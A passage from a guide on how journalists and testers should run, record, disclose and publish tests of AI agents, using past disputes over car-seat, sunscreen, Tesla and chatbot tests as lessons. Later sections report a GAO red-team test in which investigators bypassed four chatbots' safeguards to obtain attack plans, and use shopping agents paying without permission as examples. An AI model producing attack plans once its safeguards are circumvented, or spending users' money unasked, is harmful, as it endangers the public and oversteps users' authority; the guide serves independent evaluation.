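NHTSA then repeated the side test at the right speed with 11 of the 12 seats, and all 11 stayed in their bases. On 18 January, Consumer Reports (2007) withdrew its report and asked parents to suspend judgement on individual seats. Consultants hired by the magazine blamed a major misunderstanding with the laboratory, according to Fitzgerald's *Consumer Reports vows to do better* (2007). The magazine deserves some credit, because NHTSA found the mistake in data that the magazine had handed over. The agency would have had a much harder time finding it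 with only the videos of seats flying off their bases.

The worst performer, the Evenflo Discovery, was also the only seat to fail the frontal test at 30 miles an hour. Evenflo responded that it had bought Discovery seats at random and tested them 17 times in a week, and that they met federal standards every time (The Washington Times, 2007). This did not address the side-impact result, because the federal standard had no side-impact test.

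In 2007 NHTSA put child seats in cars it was already using for side-impact crash tests. Seats came off their bases in four of 38 crashes, and all four were Evenflo Discoverys. The Safety Record's *How Consumer's Union Shocking Child Seat Tests Forced the Recall* reconstructed these results from documents that its publisher, Sean Kane's firm, had sued the agency to get. In December Evenflo's representatives watched technicians install two more Discoverys in a minivan and said they were satisfied with the installation. The one seat on a base came off it in the crash.

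In February 2008 Evenflo recalled about 1.1 million seats. It admitted in its letter to owners (Evenflo, 2008) that tests by the company and NHTSA had shown the seat could separate from its base in a severe side collision. The company still denies that the seat was defective.

Re-scoring overturned the magazine's side-impact result, and repeating the test on a sled appeared to clear every seat, but a new test in real cars found that one of them came apart. A repeat test that finds no fault is weaker evidence than it seems if it leaves out something that matters on the road, as the sled test left out the rest of the car. The original report was still unreliable, because although the magazine had urged a recall of the seat that came apart, the same flawed test had also condemned several others.

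### Sixteen failures or eighteen

In June 2025 the Australian consumer group CHOICE reported that 16 of 20 popular sunscreens did not provide the protection claimed on their labels. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), reviewed the same results and counted 18 failures. The counts differed because CHOICE passed two products labelled SPF 50+ that had measured between 50 and 60, while the Australian standard requires at least 60 for that label. The difference is easy to explain because CHOICE published each product's score. If it had published only "16 out of 20", the two totals would have looked like an error.

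The lowest result was SPF 4, for Ultra Violette's Lean Screen. According to SBS's *Australia's sunscreen showdown*, the company said its own tests had found 64.32 in 2021 and, in April 2025, 61.7 for the batch CHOICE had used. In *Lean Screen SPF 50+ Testing Results*, Ultra Violette also objected that the papers from CHOICE's tests never named the product. The laboratories had tested it blind, so somebody could have mixed up the samples or put the cream in the wrong container.

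In a blind test, the laboratory doesn't know the brand and can't name it in its papers, so the tester has to keep a key that links each code to a receipt, a batch number and photographs of someone filling the plain container. Without that key, critics can fairly object that nothing ties the results to the brand. Likewise, when a newsroom removes product names from AI transcripts before scoring, someone who isn't scoring should keep the list of which transcript came from which product.

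But before publishing, CHOICE had sent another batch of Lean Screen to a laboratory in Germany, which measured SPF 5. A mix-up could explain one very low result. To explain both, two laboratories would have had to receive the wrong cream, and both wrong creams would have had to give almost no sun protection.

In August Ultra Violette withdrew Lean Screen and said that eight tests of it had given results ranging from 4 to 64. According to Beauty Independent, the company dropped the manufacturer and Princeton Consumer Research, the laboratory that had run its original test and at least seven of the other original tests. The TGA wrote to the laboratory about its concerns and got no reply, according to The Medical Republic's *More sunscreens fail the test*. On 30 September the TGA raised concerns about another 20 sunscreens (CHOICE, 2025).

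Ultra Violette had more paperwork than CHOICE, and had boasted of it, but much of that paperwork depended on a laboratory the regulator came to doubt. Good records let other people find out what a tester did, but they don't ensure that the measurement was accurate.

The two organisations also differed in how they repeated their tests. Consumer Reports crashed several units of each seat, but in one laboratory using one set of instructions, so every side-impact test repeated the same mistake. CHOICE paid a different laboratory to test a different batch, and so answered the company's best objection before the company raised it publicly.

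### Why an AI test rarely repeats exactly

Someone who doubts a sunscreen test can buy and test another bottle, but a run of an AI agent is harder to repeat, even for the reporter who did the first one.

An agent can respond differently to the same prompt partly because of how language models write. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Even if it had a 99.9% chance of drawing the same token at every step, a 700-token answer would come out word for word the same only about half the time (0.999^700), and one different word near the start can lead an agent to a different shop. Developers can often turn the randomness down through the API, but consumer apps seldom allow it. Even with the randomness set to zero, tiny rounding differences on the company's servers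 can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

Companies also change models, hidden instructions and filters without telling users. Anthropic's 100-word limit in Claude Code lasted four days, and a test run during that time would have measured a product that no longer exists. Once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test unless the model is open-weight, in which case the tester can download and keep it.

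The websites an agent uses also change. Shops sell out, alter their prices and show different pages to different visitors. A newsroom that builds its own fake shop can save the whole site and give it to anyone who wants to repeat the test, although an agent is more likely to recognise a fake shop as a test.

No one should expect an AI agent to respond in the same words twice, but repeating a test can check whether the behaviour recurs at roughly the same rate. If a company tries a prompt once, gets a good answer and announces that it couldn't reproduce the problem, it has shown very little. Testers usually reply that the product must have changed since, but that is just as weak if they have no record of what the product did before.

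### A notebook against a car's computer

In January 2013 John Broder of the New York Times drove a Tesla Model S from Washington to Connecticut to test two new fast-charging stations 200 miles apart. The battery lost much of its charge overnight in the cold, and the trip ended with the car on a flatbed truck. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, called the article "fake". Tesla had recorded the whole drive, as it had done with all journalists since a dispute with the BBC's *Top Gear*. Musk published graphs from the log with his own comments.

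Columbia Journalism Review (2013) went through the accusations one by one. The main factual ones look like this.

| What Broder reported | What the log showed | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control at about 54 miles an hour | About 60 | Little, since it was before his charge at Milford, Connecticut |
| Turned the heating down | Turned it up around then | Little, for the same reason |
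| Charged for 58 minutes at Milford | 47 minutes | Some, though the car displayed enough range when he left |
| "Limping along" at 45 near the end | Just over 50, then over 60 | Some, since driving faster uses more charge |

Broder couldn't account for the speeds. He suggested that Tesla had fitted wheels other than those specified, but this is a weak explanation because the speedometer and the log presumably used the same sensors. He had a better answer to the accusation that he had driven in circles round a car park to run the battery down, saying he was looking for the charger, which was unlit and badly signposted.

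Musk's case also had weaknesses. He said the battery never ran out of energy, but the log showed a remaining range below zero when the car stopped. In his post, which appears in Climate Spectator's *The anti-electric car report that forgot the data*, Musk also emphasized that Broder had set off on a final 61-mile leg with 32 miles on the display, "expressly against the advice of Tesla personnel". Broder said he had followed Tesla's instructions. The log couldn't settle this because it didn't record phone calls, and a recording of them would have helped Broder more than any argument about cruise control.

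Margaret Sullivan, who investigated complaints about the Times's journalism as its public editor, decided that Broder had acted in good faith but without especially good judgement. KQED's *NY Times Public Editor on Tesla Model S Controversy* (2013) quotes her criticism of his "casual and imprecise notes" and of Musk's sometimes "quite misleading" use of the car's logs. Sullivan had asked Tesla for computer-readable data instead of annotated graphs. Wallach's *Tesla Vs. The New York Times* (2013) points out that an unethical carmaker could falsify its logs to discredit a reviewer. Nobody showed that Tesla had done so, but Broder had not made a recording of his own, such as a phone video of the dashboard, to check the logs against.

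A CNN reporter soon drove a Model S from Washington to Boston without trouble. Poynter (2013) notes that the weather was about 10 degrees warmer than on Broder's drive and that the trip took one day instead of two. The car never spent a night out in the cold, which was when Broder's battery had lost most of its charge. CNN showed that the car could make the trip but did not test Broder's main complaint.

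### One viewer out of 500 million

Tesla had to switch on logging for journalists, but companies that run online services routinely log nearly everything. The watchdog group Media Matters learned how this affects testers after it published screenshots in November 2023 of major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts on X (formerly Twitter). ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recalls that Musk, X's owner, promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit". X sued in Texas within days.

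X's complaint described Media Matters' browsing in detail. It alleged that the group had used an account more than 30 days old to avoid X's advertisement filter for new users. It said the account followed only fringe accounts and big advertisers, and refreshed its feed so often that it saw 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as the average user. X also said that, out of more than 500 million viewers, only Media Matters had seen the IBM, Comcast and Oracle advertisements beside the posts in question. It complained that the group's article had mentioned none of this.

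Media Matters calls its report accurate, and argued in court that X's own complaint conceded that the advertisements had appeared where the screenshots showed them. X had told advertisers that it protected them from such placements, and one example is enough to show that the protection could fail. But the screenshots don't show how often an ordinary user would see such a placement, and a reader who didn't know about the refreshing could easily have greatly overestimated this.

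X's figure also has a weakness, because it counts how many people saw one particular advertisement beside one particular post. X carries so many advertisements and posts that nearly every exact pairing is rare, even if pairings of the same kind are common. Advertisers needed to know how often any of their advertisements ran next to any extremist post, and X had the data to calculate this.

Media Matters could have made X's complaint much less damaging by publishing one paragraph that gave the age of the account, whom it followed, how many times the group refreshed the feed and how many advertisements it saw in total. X would still have objected, and might still have sued, but it would have had far less to reveal.

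The lawsuits have gone on for three years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court told the Texas court to reconsider moving the case to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). That December another appeals court let X go on suing in Ireland and Singapore because Media Matters had waited too long to object. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that the group says it has spent millions of dollars on the litigation. The case was still in Texas on 23 April 2026, when the judge ordered Media Matters to hand over lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026).

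Media Matters has had more success against government investigations. The attorney general of Texas opened one the day X sued. In a separate case against the attorney general, an appeals court found no evidence that the group had designed its articles to mislead. The Federal Trade Commission also investigated the group and agreed to a settlement in 2026. The group's president, quoted in The National Memo, called the settlement a victory. None of these outcomes establishes whether the article was fair to X.

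The order of April 2026 matters to anyone who keeps records because a court can make a tester hand over internal messages. A joke about making the product fail may end up quoted in a judge's ruling, as the remark about finding someone to roll the Suzuki did. Deleting such messages once a lawsuit looks likely is worse and can be illegal.

### OpenAI and the "hacked" chatbot

At the end of 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in a February 2024 court filing that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and that it had taken tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. The Times's lead lawyer, quoted in ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*, said that the "hacking" was "simply using OpenAI's products" to look for evidence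 of copying. The Times told the court that it had given the model the opening words of its articles and let it continue.

The word "hacking", a poor description of typing prompts into a chatbot, got most of the attention, but the number of attempts is more informative. If 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.5%. Even a rate that low would be strong evidence that the model had stored the articles, since a model can't recite pages of text it has never seen. But it would make it unlikely that people were using ChatGPT to avoid paying for a subscription, because few readers would try 200 times to get one article. OpenAI gave a vague total and the Times's exhibit contained only the successes, so an outsider couldn't work out the rate.

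Testers of AI agents should assume that the company can count their attempts. It can probably also see what they typed, what they deleted and how long they waited between messages. Testers need to keep records that let them produce the same information before the company does.

### What to keep from each run

Suppose a consumer group reports that a shopping agent bought a £38 kettle without permission, and the company answers that the tester clicked "approve". A screen recording would settle this, but a transcript may not, because in some apps a click leaves no trace in the conversation. Each record in the table answers an objection a company could make.

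| Record | How to keep it | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Export or copy the whole conversation before closing it | "The reporter talked it into this" |
| Tool calls and their results | Save the activity log, if the product shows one, with each page or file the agent opened | "The website was wrong, not our agent" |
| Screen recording | Record the whole screen without a break, from the first instruction to the end | "The reporter clicked the button" |
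| Accounts and pages before and after | Take screenshots of the basket, inbox and card balance, and save copies of the web pages | "Nothing was really bought" |
| Start and end times | Note them to the minute, with the time zone | "We can't find this in our logs" |
| Version | Attach the configuration record | "That isn't our current product" |
| Failed and discarded runs | Number every run, and write one line on why any run doesn't count | "They kept only the bad ones" |

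Numbering the runs is the easiest of these habits and probably the most useful. If the group numbers its runs from 1 to 131 as it starts them, and 11 don't count because the website crashed or the reporter pasted the wrong prompt, anyone can see that 120 remain and why. Where possible, the tester should write down the reason for discarding a run before looking at how the agent behaved in it. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to find technical faults in runs that don't fit the story.

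Video of the test runs takes up too little storage to justify not keeping it. If each run lasts ten minutes, 120 runs make 20 hours of video, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The company may suggest that the tester edited the files, just as Wallach pointed out that a carmaker could edit its logs. The tester can guard against this with a hash, a short string of characters that a free program calculates from a file. Changing even one frame of a video produces a different string. If the reporter emails the hashes to the newspaper's lawyer at the end of each day, the newspaper can later show that nobody has altered the recordings since then. This doesn't prove that the recordings were genuine in the first place, so it helps to have a second person in the room for the most important runs.

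Testers can also ask the company for its own records of the test. In Britain and the European Union, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which may include their account logs. The company can take a month or longer to respond, and its response may be incomplete, but a reporter who asks early may find out what the company is going to say about the test.

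### What to publish and what to hold back

Readers need the wording of the scenarios, the configuration record, the scoring rule, the number of runs (including discarded ones), and the result of each run. They should also be able to read the transcript of every failure the article relies on, and a few transcripts in which nothing went wrong, so they know what normal behaviour looks like.

Before publishing their records, testers have to remove strangers' names and card numbers, working instructions for hurting people, and any prompt that would help others get those instructions. A tester who plans to repeat the test next year may also want to keep some scenarios secret, because a company can fix its product for only the published ones. In each case, the article should say what was withheld and how many runs that affects.

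NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. On request, it has given researchers newer false claims and prompts to try, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. It warns that repeating one of its tests weeks later will probably produce different answers, because new reporting has appeared, the developer has updated the chatbot, or the user has a different account, location or history. It does not regard different answers as evidence that its test was flawed.

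NewsGuard is right about the causes, and Full Fact noticed the same thing when chatbots began citing its articles. But the explanation would fit any failed attempt to repeat a test, including one that failed because the first test was wrong. Newer prompts let a researcher test whether chatbots still repeat falsehoods, but checking whether NewsGuard scored last month's answers correctly requires those answers. NewsGuard invites requests for prompts and examples "for verification", which may partly meet this need. Where it publishes only a combined score for all the chatbots, however, no company can check its own share of the failures.

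With little extra work, a newsroom can make its records easier to check by giving the complete set of transcripts, including whatever it can't publish, to one or two outsiders, such as a university group or another country's consumer organisation. The outsiders would agree in writing to store the files safely and not to republish the dangerous parts. The newsroom would agree to let them publish their conclusions, even if they find that it got the story wrong, because otherwise their review wouldn't be independent.

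### One repetition before an accusation

Before a newspaper accuses a company of selling an agent that spends customers' money without permission, it should have someone else repeat the test. This person shouldn't have designed the test or watched the first runs, and should work only from the written plan, using a separate account and computer. Repeating the test may also reveal ambiguities in the plan before publication. Consumer Reports and its laboratory misunderstood each other about the speed of a crash-test sled, and a second laboratory asked to simulate the same crash might well have noticed the problem.

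The repetition can be much smaller than the original test if the behaviour is common. Suppose the agent paid without asking in 8 of the first 20 runs, or 40%, and a colleague does ten more. Three, four or five failures would support the story. Two wouldn't contradict it, because chance often produces a gap that large between such small samples. But if the true rate were 40%, ten runs without a failure would happen only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10), so the newspaper should hold the story until it knows what was different. It might be the account, the wording or an update to the product. If the failure returns when the colleague uses the first reporter's account, that account's settings may be the cause.

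Rare failures take more runs to reproduce. If a failure happens 5% of the time, the second tester needs about 60 runs to be fairly sure of seeing it, and a small organisation may not have the resources for that. It can still publish the failure as a demonstration and state the number of runs.

Some failures can't be repeated. If an agent deletes a reader's photographs once and the company updates the product by the next morning, running the test again may never reproduce the failure. The newspaper should then ask an outsider who knows the product to go through the recording, the transcript and the state of the account before and after, and try to find an innocent explanation. If that person can't find one, the newspaper can report that the failure happened to this reader on this date.

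## What to tell the company before publication and the reader afterwards

After a colleague has repeated the test, the tester should show the company the findings. Newsrooms often send only a short email the day before publication, asking for comment. That is too little for a test, because the company has information outsiders can't get. It can look up which model answered on a given day, whether the account was trying out an unreleased feature, and how many other customers have had the same problem. The company also has a strong motive to find mistakes in the test, and the tester should want to hear about them in time to correct them.

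### Writing to the company

Suppose a consumer group finds that a shopping agent paid without asking in 8 of 20 runs, and in 4 of 10 when a colleague repeated the test. The group should finish all 30 runs before it writes to the company, because the company may change the agent as soon as it gets the letter, and the group can't add runs on the changed agent to the same total.

| Item | Send it? | Reason |
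|---|---|---|
| Each finding, as the article will state it | Yes | The company can't correct a claim it hasn't seen |
| Scoring rule and number of runs, including discarded ones | Yes | It can check the count |
| Configuration record, with dates and times | Yes | It can look up the version |
| Scenario and transcript for every failure the article describes | Yes | It can look for an innocent explanation |
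| The draft article | No | The company would start bargaining over the wording |
| Names of customers or employees who helped | No | The company might retaliate against them |
| Rivals' results | No | It doesn't need them to check its own |
| Some of the other scenarios in which the agent failed | No, but say how many | They will show whether a fix is general |

The letter should also ask questions that only the company can answer. Which model served this account on these dates? Did the account have anything ordinary customers don't have? Across all customers, how often does the agent pay without approval? A company that calls 12 failures in 30 runs unrepresentative probably has the data to show it. If it won't give a figure, the article can report that.

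Press officers can rarely judge a transcript, so testers should also send it to whatever address the company has for reporting faults. The company's replies should go to an editor as well as the reporter, because three of GM's letters about the Dateline crash reached only a producer.

Five working days is enough time for a company to respond to a simple finding, but ten is fairer if it has to search its logs or check statistics. Consumer Reports gave the road safety agency its car seat data only a few days before publishing, and the mistake came out after parents had read the article. If the company asks for longer, the tester can grant one extension, provided the company says what it is still checking.

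Security holes need a different timetable. If strangers could use one to steal from people, the tester should report it to the company immediately and normally wait for a repair before publishing the details. Security researchers often allow 90 days for the repair. If customers can protect themselves by changing a setting, the tester can publish that advice much sooner and the details later.

When the company replies, the tester should separate its factual objections from its complaints about tone. If the company says "Your reporter had switched off the approval step", the tester should check the claim and, if it is true, may have to run the test again. A general assurance such as "We take safety extremely seriously" doesn't need checking and should get very little space. If the company says it could not reproduce the failure, the tester should ask how many times it ran the test and on which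 version.

### A fix that arrives before the article

A company that gets a good letter may repair the fault within days. This helps customers, but a tester who retries the requests in the letter cannot tell whether the company repaired the agent's general behaviour or just blocked those exact requests.

Withheld scenarios can help show whether a company has fixed the general problem or only patched the examples it was sent. Suppose the group has 20 scenarios in which the agent paid without asking. It sends the company ten, chosen at random, and withholds the other ten. When the company announces a fix, the group runs all 20 again. If the agent fails in none of the ten the company saw but eight of the ten withheld, the company has probably patched only the examples. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand times. If the agent passes all 20, the fix looks general.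 If it fails in only two, both withheld, the difference could easily be chance, and the group would need more runs.

The group has to draw lots because failures often disappear on their own. An agent that fails each task half the time will pass about half of its failed tasks on a second try, even if nobody has changed it. A tester who retries only the scenarios in the letter will therefore credit the company with improvements that are due to chance. Chance affects the scenarios the group kept back in the same way, so comparing the two sets corrects for it.

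The company can use the times in the configuration record to find the tester's account and see everything else the tester typed there. The group should therefore run the withheld scenarios on a separate account and leave that account out of the letter. It should also say publicly that it withheld some scenarios, and let the company see them after the retest.

The story is still worth publishing if the company fixes the fault first, because people whose money the agent spent last month may want it back, but the article should describe the fault in the past tense. It could say that the agent paid without asking in 12 of 30 runs in October, that the company changed the agent after hearing from the group, and that the agent then asked every time in 30 runs in November. That is better than "the company has fixed the problem", since 30 clean runs don't rule out an occasional failure. The group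 should test again a month later, because later updates can bring a fault back.

### Why some testers give less notice

Another objection to early contact, besides quiet patching, is that the company may use the week to pressure the tester instead of fixing the product. Its lawyers can send threatening letters, its executives can call the publisher or a donor, and it can close the tester's account for breaking its terms of service. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) mentions lost access and legal threats as risks for researchers who probe models. A newspaper with its own lawyers can withstand this pressure, but a charity with three employees might drop a true story. The company can also publish its own account first and present the tester's finding as an old fault it has already fixed.

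These risks are real, but they mostly affect testers who write to the company too early. If the runs are complete and an outsider already has a copy of the records, the company can't destroy the evidence by closing the account or change the result with a patch. A tester who expects threats can consult a lawyer before sending the letter and give the company five days instead of ten. Giving no notice is hard to defend, because Consumer Reports, NBC and ABC all published mistakes that the manufacturer or a regulator found quickly once it had the evidence.

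### What the written standards ask for

Product testers already have rules for these exchanges. ISO/IEC Guide 46, from the two main international standards bodies, sets out general principles for comparative tests of consumer products. Its 1985 and 2017 editions both predate consumer AI agents, so a newsroom has to adapt the principles to a product that the maker can change between the test and the article.

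Before a test, Germany's Stiftung Warentest discusses the plan with an advisory board that includes people from industry. Before publication, it sends each manufacturer the measurements for its own product, without the grades, and considers any objections. Withholding the grades is useful because the manufacturer has to say whether a measurement is right before it knows how much that measurement will lower its grade. A group that ranks agents can do the same by sending each company the counts and transcripts for its agent before revealing the ranking. The group can't withhold an accusation in this way, because the company is entitled to know what it is accused of.

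The advisory board is harder to copy. Washing machines already in the shops won't change if their maker hears about a test in advance, but an AI company that hears about one could adjust its agent for it overnight. A newsroom that wants expert advice on its plan should get it from people who don't work for the companies.

The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, goes further than either. It publishes long accounts of its methods beside its investigations, often with the data and code, and has given companies its data, code and analysis before publication so that they could look for flaws. This is the best of the three models for testing an AI agent, except when it comes to the withheld scenarios.

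The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, has written a standard specifically for AI, called AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, dates AEF-1 to December 2025 on its *Governance* web page and describes it as a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. The rules on access matter mainly to evaluators who need something from the company, such as early use of a model. A reporter with an ordinary paid account needs no access agreement.

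Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence rules have large gaps. They do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and they require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly forbidding competitors to control them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, which disclosure cannot remove. This last problem is the most serious, and the easiest for a newsroom to avoid, by paying for its own account.

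### NPR prints the objection

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a test it had run with NewsGuard, which supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story the researchers wrote one neutral question, like "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR collected the results from four search engines, three of which also produced AI summaries that NPR could analyse.

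NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries did so more often than the search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

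Google told NPR that it disagreed with the methodology, that many of the "failed" responses had given useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. NPR printed this response in the body of the article, shortly after the relevant results. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. NPR also named the two companies that had not answered, SpaceXAI and Yandex.

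NPR dealt well with the complaint about useful context. It checked whether each response began with an accurate answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that did all three was a debunk, one that did none was a complete failure, and anything else was "muddled". NPR counted muddled answers as failures to debunk, but in its comparison with search engines it counted as failures only answers that had not challenged the falsehood at all. It also described a muddled answer in which Meta AI repeated a false story and raised its first doubts in the sixth paragraph, so readers can decide whether Google is right about such answers.

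It did not really answer the complaint that the questions were rare. Google is right that the test can't show how often its users get false information, and NPR should have said so beside the objection. But rare questions still matter. Someone who has just seen a post claiming that Ukraine shelled its own monastery may well ask why. Google knows how often people ask such questions but gave no figure.

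Neither Google nor NPR mentioned what seems to me a larger weakness.

All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that called every story false would have scored perfectly. Adding 15 surprising but true stories would have shown whether the chatbots could tell true stories from false ones. The test was also too small to separate chatbots with similar scores. A chatbot that debunked the false story in three-quarters of its 30 answers would have a Wilson interval of 57% to 87%.

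NPR's article also gives a small example of the patching problem. NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, and Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Bing's change protects anyone who types those questions, but it doesn't show that Bing has become better at recognising propaganda. Questions about other false stories, withheld from Microsoft, would have helped to show whether it had.

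NewsGuard tests AI companies' products and has also licensed its data to such companies, but NPR's article doesn't mention the licensing. NPR should have told readers about it, because the headline said that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well".

### Findings too dangerous to print

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of its covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 18 November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours.

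Publishing the scenarios and transcripts, as is usually advised, would have been reckless in GAO's test of AI-generated terror plans. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO left out the prompts and the specific attack instructions. It also concealed which platform produced which plan. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D, and used only the letters in its results.

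GAO assigned the scenarios at random, so its staff could not give the harder one to a platform they liked. The results still don't rank the platforms, because each was tested once and only two faced the same scenario. Masking the names keeps an attacker from learning which platform gave which kind of help, but it also means that a company with better safeguards gets no credit and customers can't choose the safer product.

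Outsiders can't check the transcripts, so it matters a great deal who did. A chatbot can write a confident plan that would never work, and most reporters couldn't tell. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, one of whom commanded a big-city bomb squad. GAO also gave its findings to the companies when they asked. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that GAO did not test every step and found some details wrong, including misplaced roads on a map.

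Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the companies used their reply in GAO's report to object that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. GAO conceded that the information was not new, but said the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The objection is a good one against that claim, because GAO needed someone to attempt the same task without a chatbot to support it. The objection does not affect the simpler finding that the platforms supplied the plans.

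SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that GAO had used a paid American account with different moderation rules. The account type and its rules belong in the configuration record, though terrorists can also use paid accounts. OpenAI and Google said that GAO had tested older versions. GAO tested in the spring and finished its report in October, so a retest on the autumn versions would have shown Congress whether the companies' improvements had worked.

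One company counted the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts. About a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third were attempts to steer the user towards something safer. That leaves almost no room for harmful answers, yet GAO got its plan. Readers can't reconcile the two accounts without the transcripts, so a tester who withholds the transcripts should ask an outside expert to reconcile the accounts and publish the conclusion.

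The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute recommends much the same balance. In a piece summarised by UK AISI, it argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withhold details that would help people cause harm. A newsroom that comes across such details by accident should give the full record to both its outside reviewers and the company.

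### How "circumvented" became "failed"

GAO's summary says that its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform and that GAO then got around them. Some of the coverage left out that the safeguards had been triggered. Raw Story's headline said that "guardrails fail", and the summary line of Dille (2026), *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, said that the guardrails had "failed to prevent" the plans. ABC News included both events in its headline by using the words "despite safeguards".

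Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who presented the findings, told interviewers that the safeguards "didn't work". The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-run comparison of 11 outlets, reports that Walsh also used the headline word "failed", but limited it to GAO's single test of each company. "Failed" is a reasonable word for safeguards that somebody has bypassed, but readers can't tell from it whether the chatbots produced the plans at the first request or after hours of work by professional investigators.

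Lichtenberg's headline in Fortune was much worse. It said Washington had "caught" four chatbots "planning terror attacks", which implied that they had been plotting before the investigators tested them. The article itself was careful and quoted Walsh's warning that the tests were not a statistically significant sample, but many people would have seen only the headline.

To help others write good headlines, testers should begin the press release with a sentence that includes what they did, such as "Investigators got around the safeguards of four chatbots and obtained plans for attacks". Everyone who gives interviews should use the same sentence.

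### Who paid, and who else pays them

Readers also need to know who stood to gain from the result. Law firms that were probably suing Toyota sponsored the research behind ABC's segment, and the man who paid for the Tesla mannequin test runs a software company. Tests funded this way can be accurate, and sometimes only a rival or a litigant will pay for one. But the backers can choose the product, the scenario and when to stop, so the article should name them near the top and say what they were allowed to decide.

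Testers also need to disclose friendly ties. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, rates AI products for children. It has worked with OpenAI since 2024, when the two announced a partnership on guidelines and educational materials. In 2025 Common Sense rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk", while ChatGPT got "moderate". In January 2026 Common Sense and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI.

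A parent who discovered the partnership afterwards might suspect favouritism. The ratings offer little evidence of it, since Claude, another rival of ChatGPT, did better than either. In November 2025 Common Sense also published research with Stanford that found ChatGPT and three competitors unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health help. Still, parents shouldn't have to investigate this themselves. An organisation with such a partnership can disclose it on the same page as the rating, and ask someone with no ties to the partner to score the partner's transcripts.

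The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, sets a stricter standard. These evaluators should not be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, do other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on the findings, and they should keep full editorial control. A small newsroom could adopt all of these conditions in an afternoon. It should also ask everyone who designs or scores a test about Bak-Coleman's missing items: past jobs, consulting, job offers, close relatives and shares in AI companies.

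### Subpoenas, visas and investigations

Testers who annoy powerful people may face legal demands for information about more than their methods. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure as a more conventional company. Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, said OpenAI had also demanded its private messages about a Californian AI safety bill. The Midas Project, another critic, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and former employees the group had talked to.

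OpenAI replied that it had good reason to ask who was funding its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the opposition. Both groups denied taking Musk's money. A company in a lawsuit is entitled to look for evidence of such funding, but it is much harder to see why the case required messages about a state bill. Although the subpoenas did not concern product tests, a group that tests OpenAI's products could easily receive one.

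The American government has put pressure on testers too. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions they disliked. One was Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who lives legally in the United States. Ahmed sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the authorities from detaining him. The Center published *Killer Apps* three months after the announcement. It does campaign for platforms to remove people, so its disagreement with the government is real, but its politics have no bearing on whether it counted chatbots' answers correctly.

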